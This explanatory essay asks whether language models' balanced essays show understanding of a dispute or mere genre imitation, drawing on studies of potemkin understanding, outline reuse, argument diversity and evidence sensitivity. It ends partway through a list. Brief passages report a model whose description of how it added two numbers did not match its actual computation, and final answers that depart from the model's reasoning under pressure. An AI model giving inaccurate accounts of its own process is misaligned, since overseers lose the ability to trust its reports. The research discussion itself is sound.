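# Error patterns in balanced essays by language models, and what they show about imitation and understanding

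## Two explanations of a balanced essay, and what an error can show

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of human writing and produce text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. People often ask them about contested issues such as immigration, nuclear power or the minimum wage, and they often answer with a balanced essay, which sets out the opposing positions without arguing for one of them. Teachers assigned such essays and newspapers printed them long before language models existed. Mistakes in these essays may help show whether the model has any grasp of the dispute or only of the form, a question that good essays leave open.

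Here is a short example, invented for illustration, on whether a city should cap rents:

> Rent control remains a contested policy. Supporters argue that it protects tenants from sudden increases and lets families stay in the neighborhoods where they work and go to school. Critics reply that it discourages construction and maintenance, and that it helps people who already have a lease at the expense of people who are looking for one. Both sides raise legitimate concerns, and a sound policy will have to weigh stability against supply.

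Someone who knew the housing debate well and was limited to four sentences could have written this, but so could someone who had never thought about housing but had read fifty essays like it and remembered which nouns tend to appear near "rent control."

One explanation, genre imitation, is that the model reproduces the usual form of a balanced essay without tracking the dispute. The other, modeled disagreement, is that the model represents who holds which position, on what grounds and against which objections, and can apply this to new questions. Neither explanation depends on whether the model is conscious. They lead to different predictions about how the model will answer follow-up questions.

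Suppose the city amends its plan so that the cap does not apply to new buildings. The essay's "critics" include at least two camps, which oppose the cap for different reasons. Some expect builders to build less, and the exemption removes much of their reason for opposing the cap. Others think that landlord and tenant should settle the price between themselves, and the exemption leaves their objection largely unchanged. If the model represents each camp's reasons, its answer should soften the objection about construction and keep the other. If the model is imitating the genre, it will more likely produce the same essay again, mentioning the exemption but repeating the warning about construction, because that warning usually comes next.

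Other questions can distinguish the two explanations in the same way. One could ask who accepts that caps reduce building and supports them anyway. Some people do, because they think keeping tenants in their homes is worth some lost construction, but the stock essay leaves them out. Or one could invent a dispute between two villages over a footbridge, which no ready-made essay covers, describe what each village wants and why, and ask which of them would object to a toll. Modeled disagreement predicts answers that follow from the villages' reasons, while genre imitation predicts fluent two-sided prose that attributes one village's reasons to the other.

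### Why a good essay settles little

Psychologists who compare animal and human minds have long worked with what they call the many-to-one mapping problem. Several different mental processes can produce the same behavior, so an observer cannot infer the process from the behavior. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, apply this problem to machines as well as animals. They call research that mainly tests whether a subject can solve a problem "success-testing". Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, had already complained that a century of such comparisons between species had produced much debate and little progress.

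The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. His owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues to the right answer, as Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recount in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a similar case in which researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model did this reliably, but it was using the names of actors, which happened to go with positive or negative reviews in that data. Swapping one name for another often flipped the classification.

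Tests of "theory of mind," the ability to keep track of what other people believe, are more relevant to balanced essays, because a writer of such essays also has to keep track of who believes what. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) collects findings that models pass the classic tests but fail when researchers reword the scenarios slightly, translate them, or require the beliefs to change as the story goes on. Writing a smooth essay on a familiar topic resembles passing a classic test in its original wording.

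Success need not rest on a trick. Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers described a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model correctly answered visual disturbances. It could have reached that answer directly from words that often appear together in medical texts, or by first identifying a diagnosis. The researchers traced the internal computation and found that it ran through components representing preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that fits the symptoms. When they suppressed those components, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence about how the model reached one answer to one prompt, but the researchers got it by examining the model's internals, whereas someone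 reading the rent control essay has only the text.

### Studying errors instead of successes

Taylor and colleagues instead recommend signature testing, which centers the research on errors, biases and other patterns in how a subject processes information. This can work because an error can be better evidence of the subject's method than a right answer. Every sound method of adding 36 and 59 gives 95, so you can't tell much about the method from the right answer. But a pupil who writes 85 has probably added 6 and 9, put down the 5 and forgotten to carry the 1.

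Researchers who study animals have used errors like this for some time. Beran's *To Err Is (Not Only) Human* reviews evidence that other primates share some of our perceptual illusions and cognitive biases. A monkey and a person may find food in quite different ways, but if the same illusion fools them both, we have reason to think their visual systems have something in common.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides the cleanest recent example for language models. The researchers built "trap" problems that look like ordinary textbook exercises but have some feature that makes the textbook method wrong. They also calculated in advance the wrong numbers that the textbook method would give. Several models returned exactly those numbers, and on the clearest trap seven of the nine configurations tested did.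 Failures were counted only on traps whose ordinary version the model could solve, so ignorance of the subject is not a good explanation. The failure rate ranged from 3 to 36 percent across the nine configurations, and weaker models were more vulnerable. Letting the models reason at length before answering reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

An error signature is a pattern of mistakes that one explanation predicts more strongly than the other. Signatures are harder to find in balanced essays because no calculation can predict the exact wrong essay. Razavi argues in *Old ideas, new twist* that it is not clear signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. An error is itself a behavior, and more than one process can produce it. The pupil who wrote 85, for example, may have misread a digit or copied from a neighbor. This objection seems right, so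 an error can shift the odds between two explanations but will rarely settle which is correct.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to build a test of understanding on errors. The name refers to Grigory Potemkin, the Russian minister said to have put up false village fronts to impress Catherine the Great.

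An exam contains a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that we trust exams anyway because people misunderstand things in a limited number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

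They formalize this using all the strings of text that bear on a concept, including definitions, examples and near misses. An interpretation *f* is a function that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f\** is the correct interpretation. *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *F_h* that agrees with *f\** on all of *S* agrees with it everywhere. A person who judges every string in *S* correctly must therefore have understood the concept, because no human misunderstanding is compatible with those answers.

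The guarantee needs a further condition for a language model. Let *F_l* be the set of interpretations that a model might hold. Keystone questions are a valid test for models if *F_l* is the same as *F_h*, that is, if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and they call each wrong answer that follows the correct keystone answers a "potemkin."

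To look for potemkins they used definitions as the keystone questions, on the view that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the same concepts in three kinds of task:

- classifying, where the model says whether a given example fits the concept;
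- generating, where it produces an example under extra constraints;
- editing, where it changes an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would represent chance. The 0.55 therefore means that about 27 or 28 percent of classifications were wrong, while the 0.40 means a failure in 40 percent of cases. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme pairs the first line with the third, completes a poem by pairing "out" with "soft," and then, when asked, correctly answers that the two words do not rhyme.

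A follow-up test checked whether the models had a wrong but consistent idea of each concept, or no consistent idea. Each model produced an example of a concept (or a deliberate non-example), then judged it in a separate query. Disagreement averaged 0.22 on a scale where 1 again means chance, and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. A consistent misconception would not produce this disagreement, so at least part of the problem is inconsistency.

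The study's obvious gap is the lack of a human comparison. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that students memorize definitions for exams all the time without being able to apply them, and asks how often people would fail. (The post also complains about the doubling, but it wrongly halves all three rates when only the classification rate had been doubled.) Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry about difficulty with examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for the rhyme but less so for some of the game theory tasks. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs, sometimes without a repeated number, that had a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse). Plenty of people who understand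 Pareto optimality would get that wrong. The post still grants that the human rate is probably not as high as 20 or 30 percent, which seems a fair guess.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old as of October 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly on newer models. The rates are therefore evidence that this kind of failure exists, but they may not reflect how common it is now. The environmental science traps suggest that it gets rarer as models improve, though they measure something slightly different.

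Balanced essays offer a parallel that Mancoridis and colleagues do not draw. When a person can state both sides of a dispute fairly, we assume they could also say which side a new argument belongs to, or who would object to an amendment. In effect, we treat the essay as a keystone question. This works for people because they usually have these skills together, but we have to check whether a language model does.

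### How far an error shifts the odds

If errors only shift the odds, it helps to have a measure of how far. The likelihood ratio is how often a pattern occurs if one explanation is true, divided by how often it occurs if the other is true. For balanced essays:

likelihood ratio = (share of imitated essays that show the pattern) ÷ (share of modeled essays that show the pattern)

Here "imitated" means an essay produced by genre imitation, and "modeled" means one produced by modeled disagreement. A ratio of 1 means the pattern does not help tell the two apart. The further the ratio rises above 1, the stronger the evidence for imitation.

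The most common error pattern is not necessarily the strongest evidence of imitation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one pattern appears in 60 percent of imitated essays and 50 percent of modeled ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2. Suppose a rarer pattern appears in 30 percent of imitated essays and 10 percent of modeled ones, which gives a ratio of 30 ÷ 10, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds of imitation by the ratio gives the new odds. If a reader starts with even odds, seeing the more common pattern raises them to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55 percent. Seeing the rarer pattern instead raises them to 3 to 1, or 75 percent.

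The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting estimate. If a reader first gave imitation a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9), the rarer pattern would raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. That reader should suspect imitation more than before but still consider modeled disagreement more likely.

The absence of a fault is also evidence, though weak evidence in this example. The rarer pattern is absent from 70 percent of the imitated essays and 90 percent of the modeled ones, a ratio of about 0.78. A reader who started at even odds would lower the probability of imitation to about 44 percent. This small change is roughly what one would expect from the many-to-one problem. An essay may also show several faults together, and combining them into one judgment is a separate problem.

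Real percentages are hard to obtain because nobody has a set of essays already sorted by the process that produced them. People who clearly know the dispute they are writing about can provide a rough estimate of the denominator, which is how often writers with understanding make a given error. If they make it about as often as language models do, the error is at most weak evidence that the models lack understanding. The missing human comparison in the potemkin study matters for the same reason, since it would have shown how often people who understand a concept fail to apply it.

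But human writers are an imperfect stand-in for a model that understands a dispute. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports experiments with a made-up verb, "blorked." People consistently worked out how to use the verb from the grammatical form they had seen, relying on the link between active and passive sentences. No language model generalized in this all-or-nothing way when it was hard or impossible to compare the new verb with the meaning of a known one. If models extend a new verb differently from people, they may also make different mistakes about a political dispute, even when they do represent who believes what. A mistake that no informed person would make is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it first appears.

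### Knowing better than the text shows

The likelihood ratio also depends on what besides ignorance could cause a fault in an essay. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what somebody is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Voudouris and colleagues explain that a distracting container once made dogs seem unaware that hidden objects continue to exist. The dogs did badly when an experimenter moved a treat behind a screen inside the container, but later tests by other methods suggested that they do have this ability. Motivation can also affect performance. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* cites a study of two hundred pheasant chicks whose scores on three foraging tasks showed no consistent differences between individuals, apparently because the tasks mostly measured how motivated each bird was.

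A language model's balanced essay can fall short of the model's competence for several reasons. If the user asked for both sides, an essay that describes only two camps has followed the instruction. A limit of 200 words leaves little room for a third camp or for the history of an argument. After a model's initial training on text, developers often train it further to answer in certain ways, which may include not taking sides on political questions. A model trained not to take sides might give two positions equal space even when it internally represents, fairly accurately, how lopsided the evidence is.

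That gap between computation and text exists in at least some cases. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studies how models that write out their reasoning before answering respond to pressure to change their answers. Sometimes the reasoning still reaches the right answer, but the final text gives a different one. A researcher who counted only changed answers would record these cases as reasoning failures, although the failure occurred in the step from the reasoning to the reply.

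Researchers can separate competence from performance by changing the conditions and seeing whether the error goes away. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small models this way. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, could say what a character in a short story believed 99.4 percent of the time, but predicted the character's resulting behavior correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 percent, so the model was systematically picking the wrong one. When the researchers added a reminder of the character's mental state, the score rose to 63.2 percent.

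According to Saxena and colleagues, recovery with help shows that the ordinary test understated what the model could achieve, but it does not prove that the model already had all the necessary knowledge. They also say that persistent errors do not prove that the model lacks the capacity. The effects of help were uneven. Giving the same model a worked example from the same story raised its score on predicting behavior to 66.0 percent but lowered its score on judging behavior from 26.2 to 14.0 percent.

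The equivalent for an essay is to lift the word limit, or to ask directly whether the dispute has more than two camps and how each would respond to the amendment. If the model then answers correctly, and the question did not give the answer away, the error in the essay was probably one of performance. Asking the model how it wrote the essay is less useful. Queloz and Beckmann mention that Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but a study of its internal computation showed that it had used a different method.

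### A range between the two explanations

One pathway in Claude estimated that the sum was around 92, another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. Either pathway alone is a crude shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann use the case to warn that finding a shortcut does not show that a model lacks understanding, since the shortcut may be one part of a sound method. They think of language models as collections of mechanisms of uneven quality, which can support or override one another.

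On this basis they reinterpret the potemkin result. They argue that GPT-4o did understand something, because it could explain the rhyme scheme and could tell that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme, but that this knowledge did not have enough control over the line it wrote. They propose distinguishing the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general the relevant machinery is) from its hold (how reliably that machinery governs the output). Patchy work can come from shallow understanding with a firm hold or from deep understanding with a weak hold, and the text alone will often not show which. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broader survey, similarly concludes that models have nearly mastered the form of language, while their ability to use what they understand is genuine but patchy and depends on how often things occurred in their training text.

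Genre imitation and modeled disagreement are best treated as two ends of a range. A model may be near one end on rent control, a subject people have written a lot about, and near the other on a dispute over fishing rights in a single bay. Both explanations can also hold within one essay, where the outline comes from the genre and the arguments come from the model's working picture of who disagrees with whom.

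## The same outline on every topic

The rent control essay makes four moves. It announces a controversy, gives the supporters' case, gives the critics' reply, and closes by granting something to each. Here is a second invented essay, on another subject:

> Few questions in energy policy divide people like nuclear power. Its backers point to steady electricity with very low emissions. Opponents worry about the price of new plants and about waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Each group has a point, and governments must balance reliable supply against cost and risk.

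The two essays have few words in common, but they make the same moves in the same order. A move is the job a passage does in the essay, such as stating a view, answering an objection or proposing a remedy. A template is an order of moves that stays the same when the topic changes. Researchers have good evidence that models reuse outlines, but this is weak evidence that the models are imitating essays without following the dispute.

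### Repetition inside sentences

Language models also reuse stock phrases word for word and overuse certain figures of speech. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses one of these figures, denying one thing and replacing it with something grander, as in "We do not sell products. We build experiences." This kind of repetition is a different fault from reusing an outline, because an editor could remove every such sentence from an essay without changing its outline.

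Sentence grammar can repeat even when the words change. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labeled each word in large collections of text with its part of speech and searched for recurring sequences of four to eight labels. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow one such sequence. About 97 percent of the film review summaries by OLMo-7B, a small open model, contained at least one recurring sequence of six labels, and making the output more random barely changed this. About three-quarters of the sequences in the model's writing also appeared in its training text, and the model had learned them very early in training.

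Shaib and colleagues call these sequences "syntactic templates." The templates describe the grammar of a phrase but not the order of an essay's parts. The rent control and nuclear power essays share an outline even though most of their sentence patterns differ.

### Why one essay cannot show a template

Only a comparison with essays on other topics can show that the outline stays the same. The rent control essay's outline might have been chosen to suit rent control, and even fifty essays on rent control might share an outline because of their subject.

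An essay's outline can also come from the prompt, as when a user asks for arguments in favor, arguments against and a conclusion. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared essays by people and models, and told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Some of the structure that those model essays share therefore comes from the prompt.

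### Comparing outlines with QUDsim

To compare outlines across topics, a researcher has to describe what each passage does while ignoring its subject. Counting shared words doesn't work, because two essays on rent control will share words even if their outlines differ. *QUDSIM* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on a linguistic theory that treats a text as a series of answers to unstated questions, called questions under discussion (QUDs).

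Their tool, QUDsim, uses the language model GPT-4o to divide each text into segments that cover one topic each, remove names and other details, and write one or two questions that each segment answers. For the critics' sentence in the rent control essay, the question might be "What harm do opponents expect?" GPT-4o then finds every sentence in the second text that answers this question. The nuclear power essay has one, so the two passages match, even though one is about housing construction and the other is about radioactive waste.

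For segment *i* of the first text and segment *j* of the second, the score in one direction is:

similarity(*i* → *j*) = average, over the questions from segment *i*, of (answering sentences in segment *j* ÷ answering sentences in the whole second text)

Suppose segment *i* yields two questions. Four sentences in the second text answer the first question, and three of them are in segment *j*, which gives 0.75. Two sentences answer the other question, and one is in segment *j*, which gives 0.5. The average is 0.625. QUDsim repeats the calculation in the opposite direction and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either score is low. If the reverse score were 0.5, the result would be about 0.56. Segments count as aligned if their combined score passes a set threshold. Scoring in both directions prevents a match when one text covers a point at length and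 the other only mentions it.

Namuduri and colleagues applied this to 90 obituaries, short stories and blog posts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to ten by people. Half of the model texts answered slightly altered versions of the prompts used for the other half, so the content had to change. The models often kept the same structure anyway, GPT-4o most often. Even two different models writing obituaries of two different people produced more similar structures than two human obituary writers did.

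One prompt was for a story in which the head of NASA must explain to the incoming President why the Earth's flatness is kept secret. GPT-4o wrote a briefing that covered the deception, the reasons for it and the burden of preventing social upheaval. Gemini wrote much the same story, both for this prompt and for a version in which the secret was that the Earth is the center of the solar system. A person given the original prompt wrote a recollection of memories. Namuduri and colleagues point out that the prompt did not specify a conversation, although "explain to the incoming President" suggests one.

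They also counted runs of consecutive aligned segments, which come closest to a template as defined here. Two texts by different models shared between 0.80 and 1.20 two-segment runs on average, depending on the models. A text by a model and a text by a person shared between 0.30 and 0.90. These ranges overlap, and Claude shared slightly more two-segment runs with people than with Gemini. Three-segment runs separate the groups better, averaging 0.27 for every pair of models and at most 0.10 for a model and a person.

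The sample was small, and the ten human texts averaged about 1,216 words, compared with 455 for the model texts. The measurement is also noisy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, QUDsim's alignments scored 0.38 against those of human annotators, while simply asking the smaller GPT-4o-mini to rate the similarity of two segments scored 0.36. The study gives reasonable evidence that models from 2024 reused outlines across topics, but none of the texts was a balanced essay.

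### Outlines in the Argument Collapse study

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with models from 2026, comes closer. It uses 1,039 essays by people from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. It also uses 448 responses, typically about 1,150 words long, from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. It leaves out questions whose answers change quickly with events.

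Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions under three conditions:

- in the basic condition, the model saw only the debate question;
- in the diversity condition, it had to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible;
- in the guided condition, it received one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote as that person.

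Another model labeled each paragraph with its role in the argument: thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication or proposal. Kim and colleagues then calculated how often one role followed another. The table gives some of these rates for people and for models in the basic condition, as percentages of all transitions out of the first role.

| Transition | *Times*, people | *Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
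|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support to more support | 50.5 | 36.0 | 54.5 | 29.7 |
| Support to proposal | 12.3 | 29.4 | 7.2 | 17.7 |
| Rebuttal to more rebuttal | 21.2 | 10.9 | 32.4 | 52.0 |
| Rebuttal to proposal | 18.2 | 36.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Concession to proposal | 14.6 | 28.5 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

The models were more likely than people to open with their thesis, and in the *Times* debates they moved from support to a proposal more than twice as often (29.4 percent against 12.3 percent). People spent longer developing their reasons. In the diversity condition, the models had instructions to vary the flow of the argument, but their outlines stayed close to those in the basic condition. The style of the paragraphs hardly changed either. Paragraphs that mainly argue from claim to claim made up 89.7 percent of the diversity essays and 71.5 percent of the human essays, because people stopped more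 often to explain something.

The models follow strong habits rather than a fixed outline, and these habits vary with the length and setting of the essay. In the *Times* debates, when the models moved on from a support paragraph, they went to something other than a proposal about 70 percent of the time. The full sequence of thesis, support and proposal made up 5.8 percent of the models' three-paragraph sequences and 1.6 percent of people's. In the longer *Boston Review* essays, it almost disappeared for both groups. The models also extended their rebuttals less than people did in the *Times* debates, but more than people did in *Boston Review*.

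The paragraph labels are also unreliable. When two of the researchers independently labeled 83 paragraphs, they chose exactly the same roles for 54.2 percent, and the labeling model matched their agreed labels for 51.3 percent. Exact agreement is a strict test, since a paragraph can have several roles. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between people and models, but a labeler that interprets models' prose differently from people's could create one.

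### Common arguments and rare ones

Kim and colleagues mainly studied what the essays argued. They extracted each essay's main argument and counted it as unique if no other essay from the same group in that debate made substantially the same one. In the *Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human essays' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. For the *Boston Review* debates, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent.

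An argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group, so the researchers calculated how often it would have none in samples of the same size from each group. For an argument with *d* matches in a group of *n*, the chance of no match in a sample of *m* is C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) ÷ C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For example, an argument with two matches in a group of nine would have no match in a sample of five about 21 percent of the time. The unique rate is the average of these chances for all arguments in the group.

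One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. The models' answers were sensible, and across the *Times* debates 77 percent of their main arguments overlapped with one a person had made.

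The 3.4 percent figure probably exaggerates the contrast. Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument for each model from several attempts, which removed some of the model's own variety before the comparison. When they asked the models for diversity, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini. So the range in the basic condition was narrow partly because the models ordinarily left out arguments they could produce.

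Even then, a typical model produced only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct main arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. All five models together produced 73.9 percent. They produced 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person had made. These results bear on how to count missing positions, but the comparison is unequal because each model had to match a whole group of invited writers, none of whom had to produce a full set of varied essays alone. One person given that task might well produce less than half of the group's arguments.

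The models' supporting reasons were also more uniform than people's. In 16 *Times* debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0 percent of the human reasons were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. For *Boston Review*, the figures were 42.2 and 16.3 percent. People tended to cite a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models appealed to "research" or a general principle. Having one model write as different people raised its share of unique reasons only to 18.4 percent.

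Another result looks more like evidence of imitation. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took strong, opposing positions in 26 debates. The models reused supporting reasons across the two sides at a rate of 12.7 percent, about twice the human rate of 6.5 percent. For example, in a debate on doping in sport, the advantage of wealthy athletes and nations appeared in an essay for legalization and in an essay against it. The model may be attaching any available reason to either side, but unequal access to drugs is relevant to both, since one can argue that legalization would worsen it or that the current ban already does. The models also repeated reasons more than people did among essays on the *same* side (60 to 66 percent, compared with 35 to 41 percent), so at least part of the difference reflects general repetitiveness.

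### Memory and training as explanations

Many of the human essays are old enough for the models to have seen them in training. To check whether this explains the results, Kim and colleagues looked separately at six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026. The pattern remained: 84.0 percent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models', and the diversity condition recovered 53.8 percent of the human arguments. However, while all six forums came after Gemini's training data ended, only one clearly did for GPT-5.5 and only one for Claude, and the developers of the other two models do not disclose their dates. Memory of the original debates therefore probably does not explain the whole pattern, but it may have contributed.

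Training after the initial stage is a more plausible influence. Developers often use automatic evaluators to score a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that score well. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators, including two trained on human preferences. Essays with a common main argument scored higher than essays with a rare one in roughly 60 to 75 percent of debates, and all but one of these results were statistically significant. When a person's essay and a model's essay made the same main argument, five of the six evaluators scored the model's essay higher in at least 89 percent of debates. The sixth, trained on preferences about creative writing, did not clearly favor either.

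A model that understands a dispute well could still learn from such evaluators to write the familiar argument in its usual form. The study does not show that the five models learned their habits this way, but the possibility makes those habits weaker evidence that the models lack understanding.

These were also opinion essays. A balanced essay does not usually end with the writer's own proposal, so the results apply to balanced essays only by inference. Models that use similar outlines when they argue for a view probably do the same when they set out both sides. Their outlines may be even more alike, because a balanced essay has a stricter form. But human writers would probably also vary less in that form, so the gap between people and models could be smaller.

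### The step from outline to imitation

The argument that a fixed outline reveals genre imitation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model uses the same outline whatever the dispute.
2. Disputes differ in shape, so an outline that suited each dispute would change from one to the next.
3. A writer who was tracking the dispute would change the outline to suit it.
4. Therefore, the model is not tracking the dispute.

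The first premise is generally true, but the outline also depends on what the user asks for. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura et al., 2026) compared 6,875 essays on two topics, written by students, by GPT-5-mini, or by students and then revised by GPT-5-mini. The revisions made the essays much more alike in how their parts connected, reducing the variance by 70 to 78 percent, but more varied in the perspectives they included. With more specific instructions, the revised essays also became more varied in the depth of their arguments. This seems to conflict with the result of the diversity condition in *Argument Collapse*, which barely changed the outlines. Perhaps a specific instruction changes more than a general request for variety, or perhaps the revised essays varied because each began with a different student's work.

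The second premise seems correct. Opponents of rent control disagree among themselves about what is wrong with it, while part of the dispute over nuclear power is about costs that people can estimate. One of the *Times* debates was about what makes astrology appealing, a question with no obvious pair of sides.

The third premise is the weak one, because people who understand a subject often write about it in a form they learned at school. Many American students learn the five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three paragraphs of support and a conclusion. A student who knows the causes of the First World War well may still list three of them in three paragraphs because the teacher expects it. The student's understanding shows in which causes they choose and how they explain them.

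Exams can even dictate how an essay ends. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) explains that the essay in Brazil's national secondary school exam, the ENEM, must end with a proposal for solving the problem under discussion. The proposal is one of five official marking criteria. In 2022 the theme was the difficulty of valuing Brazil's traditional communities and peoples. A student from such a community and a student who had never thought about the subject would both have finished with a proposal. Measuring their essays the way Kim and colleagues did would show that both move toward a proposal, but not which student knew more.

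The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss is an extreme example of this kind of training. He prepared for the *agrégation*, a French competitive exam in which candidates drew a question at random and, after a few minutes' preparation, spoke on it for an hour. *Centennial Sauvage*, published by Cerise Press, recounts that he was confident he could produce an hour's lecture "with a sound dialectic framework" on whether buses are better than trams, given ten minutes' notice. His example is evidence against both explanations. He could plainly understand a dispute, so using a ready-made framework did not show that he lacked the ability. But he could also have filled the hour without knowing much about buses or trams, so a competent lecture would not have shown that he understood the subject.

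### What a template is evidence of

If a model uses the same outline on many topics, this shows that the outline came from somewhere other than the particular dispute. When it writes "critics reply" on every topic, those words are poor evidence that it considered what the critics of a given policy think. The same is true of a closing sentence that finds merit on both sides.

Using the same outline on every topic is weak evidence about what a model knows, because a model that understands the disagreement would use it almost as often as one that only imitates the genre. People who know a subject also use forms they were taught, developers may reward familiar forms, and users often request them. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio between imitation and understanding for balanced essays, but it is probably only slightly above 1.

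Collecting more essays does not solve this, because the essays are not independent. If one habit produced the outline of all 20 essays, the twentieth adds almost no evidence beyond the first few. Multiplying an invented ratio of 1.2 for each essay would give odds of about 38 to 1 in favor of imitation, which would overstate the evidence.

A template is more informative when it does not fit the topic. A writer who understood the astrology question would have little reason to end with a policy proposal, and a model that did so would be following the template even though it did not suit the subject. The content within the outline is even more informative. When the city exempts new buildings from its rent cap, a model could keep all four moves in the same order and still remove the warning about construction from the critics' paragraph.

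## Equal space for unequal evidence

The rent control essay gives supporters a 23-word sentence and critics a 28-word one, each with two reasons. That seems fair, since people who know the housing debate well still disagree about rent caps. An essay that split its space this way on whether smoking causes lung cancer would mislead any reader who did not already know the answer.

The error is to give both sides about the same space, and present them with the same confidence, whether specialists are evenly split or nearly all agree. One symmetrical essay cannot show this error, just as one essay cannot show a fixed outline, because on an evenly split question a careful writer will produce much the same essay as a writer who always gives each side half the space.

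Evidence sensitivity is how much an essay's division of space, its confidence and its verdict change when the evidence changes. Genre imitation predicts low sensitivity, because the form calls for two sides of similar length on any topic. Sensitivity should be higher under modeled disagreement, because a model that represents the grounds for each position should detect when one side's grounds are weak.

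### Similar patterns with different causes

Journalists and media researchers use the term "false balance" for a report that presents a settled question as an open debate between comparable positions. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, notes that science communication researchers have long warned that this weakens the public's sense of how far scientists agree. False balance is a fault in a single text, and its cause may be specific to one topic. For example, an editor who fears angry letters about climate change might insist on equal time for that subject only. Fixed symmetry is a habit across topics, which is harmless when the evidence is fairly even but produces false balance when it is lopsided.

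Equal treatment is also reasonable when people disagree about values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI answers to questions like whether to tax carbon, and deliberately leaves out questions like whether the climate is changing. Climate scientists can estimate what a carbon tax would do to emissions. But they have no special authority on how much drivers today should pay to benefit people fifty years from now, so a survey of them would not show how much space each side deserves.

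A writer can give two sides equal space and then say which is right. A textbook chapter on continental drift may spend as long on the geologists who rejected the idea as on those who accepted it, and still end by stating that the continents move. Someone who measured only the space given to each side would mistake this chapter for false balance.

### Measuring evidence sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, a researcher can start with questions on which somebody has already surveyed the relevant experts. The questions should range from an even split to near unanimity. The model writes an essay on each, with the same instructions and length limit and without seeing the survey results. Readers then mark the passages that state or defend each side, leaving out the introduction and conclusion, and record:

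- the word share, which is the words for one side divided by the words for both;
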